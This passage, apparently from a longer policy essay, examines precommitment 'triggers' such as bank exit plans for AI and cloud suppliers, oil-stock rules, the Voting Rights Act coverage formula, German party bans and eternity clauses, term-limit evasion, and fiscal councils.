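The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the whole financial system. They consider how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt finance, how important the companies that depend on it are and how easily those companies could replace it. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg, but no company that mainly develops AI models. Banks that use such models through a large cloud provider are covered indirectly.

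The substitutability grade is the closest thing in current law to an indicator of fallback capacity, but banks assign it themselves. A bank that has never tried to leave its supplier may honestly rate that supplier as easy to replace. Banks also have a reason to grade optimistically, because a bank that admits it cannot leave its supplier can expect questions from its supervisor.

Designation allows the authorities to inspect a supplier and make recommendations. The supplier then has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why not. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks suspend or end their use of the supplier. Supervisors most need this power over suppliers that nobody can replace, but they can hardly order a bank to leave one.

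The exit plans are more useful. For each critical service, a bank must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house without disrupting its business or harming its customers. It must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. Its contract must oblige the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period, which helps in an orderly exit but not if the supplier has collapsed.

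Each bank's plan may be sound on its own even if the plans would fail when all the banks used them at once. Amazon Web Services has about 28 percent of the world cloud market. If it failed and all its customers moved at once, the suppliers with the other 72 percent would need to expand by 39 percent (28 ÷ 72). They have no reason to keep that much capacity idle, so someone would have to pay them to.

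### The oil-stock rule

Oil importers have paid for idle capacity for half a century. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, a group of industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and agreed to hold emergency stocks. Each must now hold at least 90 days of net imports, based on the previous year. Governments can store the oil themselves or require companies to do so.

The 1974 agreement also contained a trigger. If the group lost, or could reasonably expect to lose, at least 7 percent of its normal oil supply, every member had to cut consumption by 7 percent and share the available oil under a formula. At 12 percent, the cut rose to 10 percent. The agency's secretariat would certify the shortfall, and the measures would take effect unless a special majority of members voted to stop them. On paper this was one of the strongest precommitments governments have made to each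 other, because a country that opposed acting had to gather enough votes to block the measures.

The members never activated the trigger in the agency's first 50 years. Its first serious test came in 1979, when the Iranian revolution cut oil exports. The group's shortfall stayed below 7 percent, but prices more than doubled as buyers rushed to build up stocks. The threshold measured only lost supply, so it did not capture the damage from rising prices and panic. In 1984 the members added a procedure that lets them agree to release stocks at any level of shortfall. They released stocks together five times between 1991 and 2022: during the Gulf War, after Hurricane Katrina, during the war in Libya and twice after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

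The trigger failed, but the stocks it was meant to govern turned out to be useful. If a country imports all its oil and loses 7 percent of its supply, 90 days of stocks could in theory cover the gap for 90 ÷ 0.07, or almost 1,300 days. Reserves that large let governments use their judgment about when to respond. The stock rule is weak, however, because breaking it carries no real penalty. Australia fell below 90 days in 2012 and remained there for years.

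### Restoring capacity or reporting its loss

A register of suppliers, a published substitutability grade and an untested exit plan only show how dependent an institution is. So does a rule requiring a hospital to announce when too few of its radiologists can read scans without AI. Such reports are easy to produce and may prompt someone to act, but publishing one does not in itself make the hospital better prepared.

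Drills measure fallback capacity and give staff practice working without AI. For example, a hospital could turn off its AI system for one unannounced day a month and record how many urgent scans its staff read correctly and on time. The result would be harder to fake than a survey. One day a month is much less practice than in the skill-loss model of *The enrichment paradox*, where people did a fifth of their tasks unaided.

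Reserve staff are the closest equivalent to stored oil, but skills deteriorate faster than oil. A list of retired radiologists is little use unless the hospital pays them to come back and practise. Like the oil requirement, the rule could oblige hospitals to be able to read all urgent scans for 90 days without their main AI supplier. It should apply from the start, because if it takes effect only after the last experts have left, nobody will be there to train their replacements.

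Funded alternatives cover work that people can no longer do fast enough. A health service could pay a second supplier to keep capacity ready, or store an open-weight model on its own computers and test it regularly. No supplier can withdraw a model the service already holds, so an open-weight model with almost no market share may still be valuable as a fallback. The service would need enough hardware to run the model, and funding that continues in years when it isn't needed.

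## Triggers tied to the loss of electoral competition

Electoral competition is harder to test than a hospital's fallback capacity, which can be tested with a drill. The clearest proof that a government can lose an election is that it loses one, and some popular governments go decades without losing.

### Telling a popular government from an unbeatable one

The Botswana Democratic Party won every national election from 1965 to 2019. Anyone who measured competition by whether the ruling party changed would have rated Botswana uncompetitive for half a century. In October 2024 the party fell from 38 seats to 4 and handed over power within days.

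Alternation is also a slow indicator. If the opposition has a one-in-three chance of winning each election, the government will still win four in a row about 20 percent of the time. To keep false alarms below 5 percent, a rule would have to wait for eight straight wins, or 32 years with elections every four years.

Other signs appear sooner, but each can mislead:

| Sign | When it appears | How it can mislead |
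|---|---|---|
| Barred candidates | Often months before a vote | A court may have good grounds, and some rivals may be too frightened to stand |
| Unequal media access | Months or years before a vote | Small parties get less coverage anyway, and online reach is hard to count |
| Expert ratings | Up to 15 months after the event | Experts may share the same biases |
| Wide vote or seat margins | On election night | The government may be popular, or the electoral system may exaggerate its lead |
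| No change of government | After several elections | The government may be popular |

A simple count of barred candidates would treat a ban based on an invented charge the same as the five-year ban a French court imposed on Marine Le Pen in March 2025 after convicting her of embezzling EU funds. Large seat margins are also hard to interpret, because competitive elections can produce them. In 2024, Britain's Labour Party won 63 percent of the seats with 34 percent of the vote and replaced the governing party.

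Expert ratings can take such context into account. The best known come from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that surveys several thousand specialists and adjusts statistically for those who grade harshly. Each March it publishes ratings for the previous calendar year. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng pointed out that countable signs, such as how often incumbents lose, showed little of the worldwide decline in democracy found in expert ratings. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. Researchers at V-Dem replied that governments now tilt elections in subtler ways, which such counts miss. Until that dispute is settled, a low rating alone justifies a meeting of neighbouring states, but not sanctions.

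An unbeatable government, unlike one that is merely popular, would stay in power even if enough voters turned against it. Nobody can observe this directly, but a rule can require both an obstacle to competition and the result it should produce, such as barred candidates and a sudden jump in the winning margin. A popular government in a fair contest would show only the jump. Requiring both gives somewhat less warning, because the rule has to wait for the result.

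### The Voting Rights Act formula

The United States used a pair of this kind in the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Since 1890, southern states had used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and local officials decided who passed. One Louisiana official accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" as a white applicant's interpretation of the state constitution, according to *South Carolina v. Katzenbach*, the 1966 Supreme Court decision that upheld the act. The Justice Department could sue, but preparing one case could take 6,000 hours of work. In the county that includes Selma, Alabama, four years of litigation raised the number of registered Black voters from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black adults.

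Section 4(b) of the Voting Rights Act replaced these lawsuits with a formula. It covered any state or county that met two conditions:

- On 1 November 1964 it required voters to pass a literacy test or a similar device, such as proof of good character.
- Fewer than half of its voting-age residents had registered by that date, or fewer than half voted in that month's presidential election.

The Attorney General certified the first condition and the Director of the Census the second. No court could review their findings, which became final on publication. President Johnson signed the Act on 6 August 1965, and both officials made their findings on Alabama the same day (*United States v. County Comm., Hale County, Alabama*, S.D. Ala. 1977). By 7 August the formula covered seven states and parts of two others.

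Covered places had to stop using the tests at once. They also needed advance federal approval, called preclearance, for any change to their voting rules. To get it, they had to show the Attorney General or a federal court in Washington that the change had no discriminatory purpose or effect. If the Attorney General raised no objection within 60 days, the change could go ahead.

The ban on tests therefore took effect automatically, while preclearance blocked new voting rules unless the jurisdiction showed they were not discriminatory. A third response, sending federal examiners to register voters, was slower and depended on the Attorney General's judgment. After three months, only 177,443 of the South's 3 million disenfranchised Black citizens had qualified to vote in the covered states, Time reported, and civil rights leaders complained that the Justice Department had sent too few examiners.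 By early 1966, examiners had gone to 37 counties.

Congress already knew most of the places it wanted to cover and had looked for a formula that described them. The formula also covered places outside the South, including Alaska. Within months, Alaska, three Arizona counties and one Idaho county had applied to leave, which required showing that they had not used a test to discriminate in the past five years. This exit route reduced the harm from false alarms, so Congress could use a blunt threshold.

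### What happened to registration

The Economic Policy Institute's *Black voter registration in selected southern states* gives the share of Black adults registered before and after the Act:

| State | March 1965 | September 1967 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi (covered) | 6.7% | 59.8% | +53.1 |
| Alabama (covered) | 19.3% | 51.6% | +32.3 |
| Louisiana (covered) | 31.6% | 58.9% | +27.3 |
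| Georgia (covered) | 27.4% | 52.6% | +25.2 |
| Virginia (covered) | 38.3% | 55.6% | +17.3 |
| South Carolina (covered) | 37.3% | 51.2% | +13.9 |
| Arkansas (not covered) | 40.4% | 62.8% | +22.4 |
| Florida (not covered) | 51.2% | 63.6% | +12.4 |
| Texas (not covered) | 53.1% | 61.6% | +8.5 |
| Tennessee (not covered) | 69.5% | 71.7% | +2.2 |

Registration rose by an average of 28 points in the six covered states and 11 points in the other four. The 17-point difference is only a rough guide to the formula's effect, because the uncovered states started higher and had less room to improve. It also combines the effects of ending the tests, sending examiners and requiring preclearance.

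Ang (2018), in *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?*, isolated the effect of preclearance by studying the places that Congress brought under it in 1975. Preclearance raised turnout there by 4 to 8 percentage points in the long run, mainly through lasting gains among minority voters. It also provoked a backlash among racially conservative white voters, and support for the Democrats fell sharply.

### Why the Supreme Court struck the formula down

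Congress had meant the formula to last five years. It renewed the Act in 1970 and 1975, each time adding places that met the conditions at a more recent presidential election. In 1982 and 2006 it renewed the Act for 25 years without changing the formula. In 2013 the formula's newest data were still from 1972, and they would have been 59 years old when the Act was next due to expire.

An Alabama county challenged the law, and in *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (2013), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held the formula unconstitutional. They reasoned that a law that treats states differently must be justified by "current needs". In Mississippi, the white registration rate was 63 percentage points higher than the Black rate in 1965, but 4 points lower by 2004. The justices did not strike down preclearance itself, and they invited Congress to write a new formula, which it has not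 done.

The law's defenders argued that the figures were good because the law was working. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg compared ending preclearance to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm "because you are not getting wet". The Attorney General had objected to 14.2 percent of proposed changes in the law's first decade but only 0.16 percent in the decade before the 2006 renewal. The drop could mean that states had stopped trying to discriminate, or that they no longer proposed changes they expected to be blocked. The majority answered that if deterrence justified keeping the law, no record could ever be clean enough to end it.

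Both arguments have merit, and we cannot decide between them from the figures because the indicator already reflects the response. Bond and colleagues found the same difficulty with share prices. One way to learn more would be to release a few places at a time and watch what they do. After 1982, the Act allowed something like this by letting individual counties leave after ten clean years.

### After Shelby County

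Texas announced within 24 hours of the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling in Shelby County v. Holder that it would enforce a voter identification law that federal review had held up. North Carolina soon passed a broad set of restrictions, which an appeals court struck down three years later because they targeted Black voters. Preclearance, the federal review that the ruling effectively ended, would have stopped those restrictions from taking effect while officials reviewed them.

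Researchers disagree about how much turnout suffered. *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025) compared formerly covered counties with the rest of the country and found that identification laws clearly changed, but the gap between Black and white turnout did not widen significantly. But *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap* (Morris and Miller, University at Buffalo, 2025) used nearly a billion voter records and found that the gap between white and nonwhite turnout grew twice as fast in formerly covered counties as in similar counties elsewhere between 2012 and 2022. An earlier Brennan Center study put the increases at 9 and 5 points respectively, according to NPR (2024).

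The choice of comparison counties and the period studied may each explain part of the disagreement. The Brennan Center found the largest difference in 2022, after the last election that Komisarchik and White discuss. The evidence that states changed their laws once the trigger was gone is therefore stronger than the evidence that fewer people voted as a result.

The Supreme Court weakened another part of the Act in April 2026. It ruled that section 2, the nationwide ban on discrimination in voting, had not required Louisiana to add a district where minority voters were the majority, and that the state's map was therefore unconstitutional, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). Alabama then redrew a district held by Shomari Figures, a Black Democrat. A lower court had found that the new lines gave candidates preferred by Black voters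 "zero chance of winning there". Figures won in November anyway, helped by high Black turnout, according to NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026). A court can therefore misjudge which candidates are able to win a district, even with years of evidence about it.

### Enforcers from outside the country

The Voting Rights Act relied on a federal government stronger than the states it restrained. No such authority stands above a national government, but foreign governments can withhold money or recognition.

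The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency founded in 2004, ties aid to a yearly scorecard. Under rules introduced for 2012, a country had to pass at least half of 20 indicators, including control of corruption and either political rights (more than 17 points out of 40) or civil liberties (more than 25 out of 60). Freedom House, an American non-profit, supplied both democracy scores. The agency's board could still choose among countries that passed, and could stop aid without waiting for the next scorecard.

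The board cancelled about $62 million of a $175 million programme in Nicaragua after disputed local elections in 2008. Daniel Ortega's government let the results stand, and before the 2021 presidential election it jailed several would-be challengers. In 2016 the board halted a planned grant of about $472 million to Tanzania after the authorities in Zanzibar annulled an election and reran it. The main opposition party had boycotted the rerun, and the result stood despite the board's decision.

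Promising aid seems to work better than withdrawing it. Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc found in 2006 that countries able to compete for the aid improved on about 25 percent more indicators than other countries. A 2012 study by Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher found a strong early effect on corruption, which faded as governments became less sure when they would be paid and how much. Neither study shows that aid can persuade a government to risk losing an election. The agency has also proved unreliable as an enforcer. In April 2025 the Trump administration moved to close most of the agency's programmes, though it later let some continue.

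The African Union's trigger is simpler. The union's founding treaty excludes governments that take power by unconstitutional means, and its Peace and Security Council suspends them. In 2016 Jonathan Powell, Trace Lasley and Rebecca Schiel analysed more than 200 coup attempts in Africa since 1950 and concluded that the policy had helped reduce coups. But soldiers seized power ten times in eight countries between August 2020 and November 2025. The union suspended all eight, and seven were still suspended at the end of 2025. It had readmitted Gabon that April, after the general who led the coup there won a presidential election. Under the union's own charter on democracy, coup leaders should not stand.

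The rule is easy to apply because a coup is easy to recognise, but it applies only after the takeover has happened. The charter also prohibits changing a constitution to prevent a democratic change of government, but the African Union has been far more reluctant to enforce that prohibition. In 2009 Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja, dissolved the parliament and the constitutional court and held a referendum to stay in office. The union suspended Niger only in 2010, after soldiers had removed him.

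### Keeping the formula up to date

The Voting Rights Act's end dates did not keep its formula current, because Congress could renew the law without updating the formula. Updating the formula in 2006 would have meant deciding which states to add and which to release, with members from those states voting.

The *John R. Lewis Voting Rights Advancement Act of 2026* would have the Attorney General annually update the list of states that need preclearance. A state would need preclearance for ten years if it had 15 voting rights violations in the previous 25 calendar years, or 10 violations if the state itself had committed at least one of them. Senators Durbin and Warnock submitted the text as an amendment in March 2026, and the Senate set it aside without adopting it.

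A rolling count is a clear improvement, but this one depends on court judgments, settlements and the Attorney General's objections. If courts make discrimination harder to prove, the count will fall even if discrimination does not. The bill also rewrites section 2 to try to prevent this. An Attorney General who dislikes the law could be slow to update the list.

McCormick Huhn (2026) proposes an earlier indicator, population change. Preclearance would apply around the time that, for example, members of minority groups become a majority of a place's eligible voters. Psychological research suggests that the temptation to suppress votes is greatest then. This indicator is hard for a state to manipulate, but it would flag many places that had done nothing wrong.

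The choice of indicators also needs a scheduled review, because new data alone would not have kept the 1965 formula effective. Congress suspended literacy tests nationwide in 1970, so a formula based on current tests would soon have covered no jurisdictions. Officials had meanwhile turned to other methods, such as redrawing districts and replacing elected posts with appointed ones.

The standard should stay fixed when the data change. The Millennium Challenge Corporation compares each country's control of corruption with the median for its income group, but since 2012 it has used fixed scores for democracy. If it used the median for democracy too, a general decline would lower the passing score, and a country could pass by declining more slowly than others in its group.

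In the running example, where neighbouring states must consult if electoral competition falls, the treaty could require a new calculation every year and a review of the indicators every five years. The reviewers' changes would take effect unless two-thirds of the member states, excluding the one under scrutiny, voted against them. The government under scrutiny could still try to stall the review by refusing to appoint reviewers or pay its share, so the other states would need the power to appoint the reviewers and fund the work without it.

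## Constitutional self-defence: party bans and unamendable clauses

A country can also write triggers against the loss of electoral competition into its constitution. Some constitutions let a court ban a party that is trying to end democracy, and some contain clauses that no majority may amend. In both cases judges usually make the final decision, so the protection lasts only as long as they are independent of the people they must restrain.

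### Militant democracy

Scholars call this kind of self-defence militant democracy, a term from two articles by Karl Loewenstein, a legal scholar who left Germany after Hitler came to power. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, Loewenstein (1937) argued that fascism was a technique for winning power rather than a set of ideas, and that it worked because democracies let their enemies make full use of free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament. He concluded that a democracy could restrict these freedoms for people who were using them to end it.

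Loewenstein's main example was the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that Hitler destroyed. It passed a law to protect itself in 1922, after the assassination of Foreign Minister Walther Rathenau, but Bavaria defied the law and the courts weakened it. A national ban on political uniforms in 1932 lasted less than two months. The time to amend the constitution against the extremists had run out in September 1930, more than two years before Hitler took office, when an election left the democratic parties unable to pass an amendment without the extremists' votes.

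The second article, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, sorts the defences of Europe's remaining democracies into fourteen groups and calls banning subversive movements the most comprehensive and effective. Loewenstein thought that countries that acted soon after 1933 did better than those that waited. In most of these countries, the government decided which groups to ban, and only some allowed appeals to a court.

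There was little evidence that these laws worked. Loewenstein's model was Czechoslovakia, where the local Nazi party had dissolved and reappeared under another name. In 1935 the new party won 44 seats, one fewer than the leading Czech party. Loewenstein credited the law with keeping the new party peaceful, but in 1938 the party helped Germany take over the border regions. Banned movements also re-formed in France and Romania.

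### Germany's two triggers

The Weimar constitution let two-thirds of parliament change anything. In March 1933, with storm troopers in the hall and many Communist deputies under arrest, parliament used that procedure to let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own. West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, was designed to close that route. Article 79(3) prohibits amendments that affect human dignity, the basic principles of the state (such as democracy and the rule of law) or the federal system. Lawyers call such a provision an eternity clause. Article 21 allows the Federal Constitutional Court to ban parties.

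| Part of the trigger | Party ban (Article 21) | Eternity clause (Article 79(3)) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A party seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order, or endangers the state's existence | An amendment affects one of the protected principles |
| Who may apply | The Bundestag (the elected parliament), the Bundesrat (the chamber of state governments) or the federal government | Among others, the federal government, any state government or a quarter of the Bundestag's members |
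| Who decides | The Constitutional Court, with at least six of eight judges in favour of a ban | The Constitutional Court, where a tie saves the amendment |
| Response | The party dissolves, and the state may confiscate its assets | The amendment is void |

Neither trigger takes effect automatically, because nobody has a duty to apply to the court. The court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). It came closest in 1970, when three judges dissented from a ruling that upheld an amendment on secret wiretaps. The clause may deter bad amendments, or it may be that no German majority has wanted to pass one. The record fits both explanations, as it does for preclearance under the Voting Rights Act.

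### The party cases

The court has banned only two parties in 75 years, as Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) notes, and both bans date from the 1950s.

| Party | Application | Outcome | Recent election result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazis | November 1951 | Banned, October 1952 | 11% in Lower Saxony, 1951 |
| Communist Party | November 1951 | Banned, August 1956 | 2.2% nationally, 1953 |
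| National Democratic Party (NPD) | 2001 | Case dropped, March 2003 | 0.4% nationally, 2002 |
| National Democratic Party (NPD) | December 2013 | Ban refused, January 2017 | 1.3% nationally, 2013 |

According to *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* (Theil, 2017), the first NPD case failed chiefly because the intelligence services had informants high up in the party. Collecting evidence this way damaged it, because it was hard to tell which of the party's statements were its own. Four of the seven judges wanted to continue, but continuing required six votes. In the second case, the Bundesrat had to convince the court that the services had deactivated all such informants.

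In 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to ban the National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD), although the judges agreed unanimously that it wanted to replace democracy with an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans and was working systematically towards that goal. The court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) call a party ban a democracy's "sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one". Under its 1956 standard, the court could ban a party with no foreseeable chance of success. It now requires specific and weighty signs that the party could possibly succeed, a condition known as potentiality. The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in any state or federal parliament, and the other parties refused to work with it, according to the court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017).

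### Too weak to ban, then too strong

The new standard makes sense under the error-cost rule, since an extremely unlikely danger doesn't justify a response that does serious harm. But it means waiting until a hostile party has grown, and a mistaken ban does more harm when the party is larger.

Suppose the end of democracy would do 100 units of harm, and a mistaken ban does 1 unit of harm for each percent of voters who lose their party. For a party with 1 percent support, a ban is worthwhile if the probability that the party would end democracy is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. At 21 percent support the cutoff is about 17 percent, and at 44 percent it is about 31 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that a party's growth strengthens the case for a ban only if the probability that it would end democracy rises faster than the cutoff.

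The court left some room to act early, because it requires only that success be possible, not that the danger be imminent. Germany also created a milder response than a ban in 2017, with an amendment that allows the court to cut off a hostile party's state funding without showing that the party could succeed. In January 2024 the court did this to the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, for six years. This follows the principle of graduated thresholds, with a milder response for weaker evidence of danger.

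### The dispute over the AfD

Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 20.8 percent of the vote in the federal election of February 2025 and 43.8 percent in the state of Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026. On 8 December the state parliament elected the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund as premier, making him the first far-right politician to lead a German state since the Second World War, according to Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). The AfD holds 39 of the 83 seats and Siegmund received 44 votes in a secret ballot, so at least five members of other parties must have voted for him. In 2017 the other parties' refusal to work with the NPD had been one reason not to ban it.

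On the same day, ten of the sixteen states, which hold 42 of the Bundesrat's 69 votes, backed a plan for a working group to examine a ban on the AfD or a cut in its state funding, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen*. The Bundesrat is due to take up the plan on 18 December, and the group would report by November 2027. If the Bundesrat applied immediately afterwards and the case took as long as the second NPD case, the ruling would come around the end of 2030. A ruling before the next federal election, due by March 2029, would require a case as quick as the one in 1952.

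Supporters of a ban think there is already enough evidence. *Bundestagsabgeordnete drängen nach Gutachten auf AfD-Verbotsprüfung* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, concluded in an opinion of about 1,500 pages that the AfD is unconstitutional. At least 1,051 jurists then called for ban proceedings without delay, according to n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). Tim Klüssendorf, general secretary of the Social Democrats, warned that the AfD could sweep away parties that rely on argument alone.

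The opponents include several leading Christian Democrats. Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, expects an application to fail. Thorsten Frei, who leads the party's group in the Bundestag, fears it would have the opposite of the intended effect. A failed application would let the AfD claim that the country's highest court had cleared it, while a successful one would deprive a fifth of voters of their party. In a May 2026 poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47 percent opposed a ban and 38 percent supported one.

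Hendrik Wüst, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, joined the states' plan but said that a ban cannot be the answer to the election of an AfD premier. He is right as far as the party's aims are concerned, because winning an election does not prove that a party wants to abolish elections. But electoral success matters a great deal for potentiality, the requirement that a party have a realistic chance of achieving its aims, and the AfD would probably meet it. The legal dispute is therefore mostly about the party's aims.

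The monitor here is Germany's domestic intelligence agency, which classified the whole AfD as confirmed right-wing extremist in May 2025. The party sued. The agency has filed its written reasons, according to *Verfassungsschutz begründet AfD-Einstufung vor Gericht* (2026), and hearings begin in Cologne in March 2027. Even if the agency wins, nobody will have to apply for a ban. The classification resembles the watch lists for American banks, which gave regulators a warning but no duty to act on it. A drafter could require each body entitled to apply for a ban to vote on whether to do so within six months of a court confirming the classification, and to publish its reasons.

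Delay also gives a party time to gain control of the bodies that can apply to ban it. The AfD-led government in Saxony-Anhalt now controls four votes in the Bundesrat. If the party won a majority in the Bundestag and formed the federal government, it would control two of the three possible applicants.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court acted much faster. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had declared no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election with 23 percent. The court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence reports that described coordinated TikTok accounts, hidden payments and signs of a foreign state's involvement. On 6 December, with the second round two days away and Romanians abroad already voting, the court annulled the whole election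 on its own initiative.

Defenders of the decision argued that hidden money and fake accounts had given one candidate an illegal advantage and misled voters. Waiting until after the second round might also have meant removing an elected president. Critics replied that nobody had tested the intelligence in an open hearing or shown how many votes the campaign had changed. Elena Lasconi, who would have faced Georgescu in the second round, also condemned the ruling. Romanian journalists later reported that a governing party had paid for part of the TikTok campaign, which weakened the claim of foreign interference. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, concluded in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely on classified intelligence alone.

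The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, and in May 2025 the centrist Nicușor Dan beat another far-right candidate by 54 to 46 percent. Romania still had a competitive election, but without the candidate who had led the first one. The critics have the better argument on procedure, because the court had the power to annul the election but no rule set in advance how much interference would justify doing so or what evidence would prove it, so even a correct decision looked improvised.

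### Term limits and the leaders they restrain

Germany and Romania used these powers against challengers, whereas a presidential term limit must constrain an incumbent, who often has influence over the court that must enforce it.

In February 2010, Colombia's Constitutional Court voted seven to two to block a referendum on allowing President Álvaro Uribe a third term. His second term had been made possible by an amendment that the court accepted in 2005, and his supporters had then collected signatures for the referendum. The court found serious violations in how the campaign had raised money and how Congress had passed the bill. It also held that the power to amend the constitution does not include the power to replace it, and that a third term would upset the balance between the president and the bodies meant to check him. Colombia has no written eternity clause, so the judges had developed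 this limit on amendments themselves. Uribe accepted the ruling.

Honduras had one of the world's strictest unamendable clauses. Its 1982 constitution banned re-election, made the ban unamendable and said that anyone who proposed changing it would immediately lose office and be barred from public posts for ten years. The penalty was self-executing, with nobody assigned to certify that it had been triggered. This became a problem in 2009, when President Manuel Zelaya planned a poll on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. Soldiers flew him out of the country, and defenders of the removal said the clause had already ended his presidency, although no court had ruled on that.

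Six years later the clause failed to stop a better-placed incumbent. In December 2012 the Honduran Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, had dismissed four of the five judges who heard constitutional cases. In April 2015, with Hernández now president, the judges now hearing those cases set the clause aside, ruling that it violated basic rights. Hernández won a disputed second term in 2017. Courts in Nicaragua and Bolivia also treated re-election as a right, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2021 that there is no right to indefinite re-election.

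El Salvador's constitution also banned amendments to its rule on the alternation of presidents. In May 2021 a new legislature controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party dismissed the constitutional judges on its first day. In September their replacements ruled that Bukele could run for immediate re-election, and he won in 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote. On 31 July 2025 the legislature voted 57 to 3 to allow indefinite re-election.

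These cases fit a wider pattern. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) studied presidents around the world since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time in office tried to stay, and about two-thirds of those attempts succeeded, so roughly 22 in every 100 evaded the limit. Public resistance defeated more attempts than courts did, and Colombia's ruling was a rare case of a court stopping one. The other two-thirds of presidents left without trying to stay, though nobody knows how many would have left without a limit.

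### Objections and replies

An eternity clause binds later majorities more tightly than any other trigger because they cannot repeal it, so Elster's point about binding other people applies in full. Defenders reply that a parliament would also bind its successors if it abolished elections. Article 146 of the Basic Law also offers a way out by letting the German people adopt a new constitution, though scholars dispute whether that constitution could abandon the protected principles.

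Incumbents can also misuse party bans. In October 2017 Cambodia's government asked the Supreme Court to dissolve the main opposition party, which had won about 44 percent of the vote in 2013. The court's president, who belonged to the ruling party's leadership, announced the dissolution in November, and the ruling party won all 125 seats the next year. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, objects to the theory itself, describing Loewenstein's version as a form of conservatism that can harm democracy. Loewenstein gives this criticism some support by calling in his conclusion for a "disciplined" or even "authoritarian" democracy.

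Good procedure is the usual answer to the risk that party bans will be abused, but it works only while the court is independent. Germany separates the applicants from the judges, requires six votes for a ban and sets a demanding threshold, and its court has banned parties in only two of the four cases above. A government that controls its judges can use a ban to entrench itself, so a country whose courts are already weak may be safer without the power to ban parties.

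Dependence on courts is a harder problem, as Honduras and El Salvador show. An unamendable clause at least forces a leader to deal with the judges first, in public. El Salvador's legislature dismissed the constitutional judges more than four years before it allowed indefinite re-election. A drafter could make such a dismissal a threshold in itself, with a response from an enforcer outside the country, and gain most of those four years as lead time.

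Ginsburg and Huq (2018), in *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*, doubt that party bans and eternity clauses will work against slow erosion. An eternity clause applies to one amendment at a time, and a ban requires proof that a party's aims are hostile to democracy. A government can weaken its rivals through many small changes, none of which crosses a threshold alone, as Hungary's did after 2010.

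### When the clause protects the wrong thing

A clause can also entrench something that later generations ought to be able to change. In March 1861 the United States Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently barred any amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the country abolished slavery by amendment in 1865. The one entrenched provision left in the American constitution prevents any state from losing its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, although California now has more than 65 times as many people as Wyoming.

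The Honduran clause went further by punishing people for proposing a change. A single-term limit is reasonable, but many democracies allow two terms, and a country should be able to discuss which it prefers.

Entrenching the means of changing course is therefore safer than entrenching any particular arrangement. A clause that guaranteed every defendant a human judge might look wise now but harmful in thirty years, if AI systems turned out to be fairer. A clause that preserved the legislature's power to withdraw any authority it gave to an AI system would let later voters choose between human and AI judges.

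## Who could be trusted to measure: fiscal councils and statistical agencies

Every trigger needs someone to measure its indicator, and a government that can replace its judges can usually replace its statisticians more easily. Parliaments already face this problem with budgets, because a finance ministry both spends the money and forecasts revenue.

Suppose a rule limits the deficit to 3 percent of GDP, the economy produces 1,000, and taxes bring in 40 percent of that. If the ministry expects no growth, it can spend 430. If it forecasts 2 percent growth, expected revenue rises to 408 and the ministry can spend about 439. If the growth never comes, the deficit is 39, or 3.9 percent, although the budget complied with the rule when parliament passed it.

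### What a fiscal council does

An independent fiscal council is a public body that checks such figures without taking orders from the ministry. It examines the budget before parliament votes on it, unlike an audit office, which examines spending after the event. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counted 54 councils at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010. Of these, 81 percent assess the government's forecasts, 78 percent check whether budgets follow the fiscal rules, 39 percent estimate what new measures will cost and 31 percent prepare their own forecasts.

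A council estimates a bill's cost by projecting revenue and spending under existing law, repeating the projection with the bill included, and taking the difference. It can do this quickly. When Hungary's parliament debated the 2010 budget, members proposed some 1,400 amendments. Staff at the country's fiscal council picked about 300, costed them in three days and found that most broke a rule against adding to the deficit, according to Kopits (2011), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions*.

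Fiscal councils rarely have the power to stop a budget. They publish their findings and hope that voters and investors will punish a government for a dishonest budget. A council therefore only monitors, and someone else has to act on what it finds.

### What protects a council

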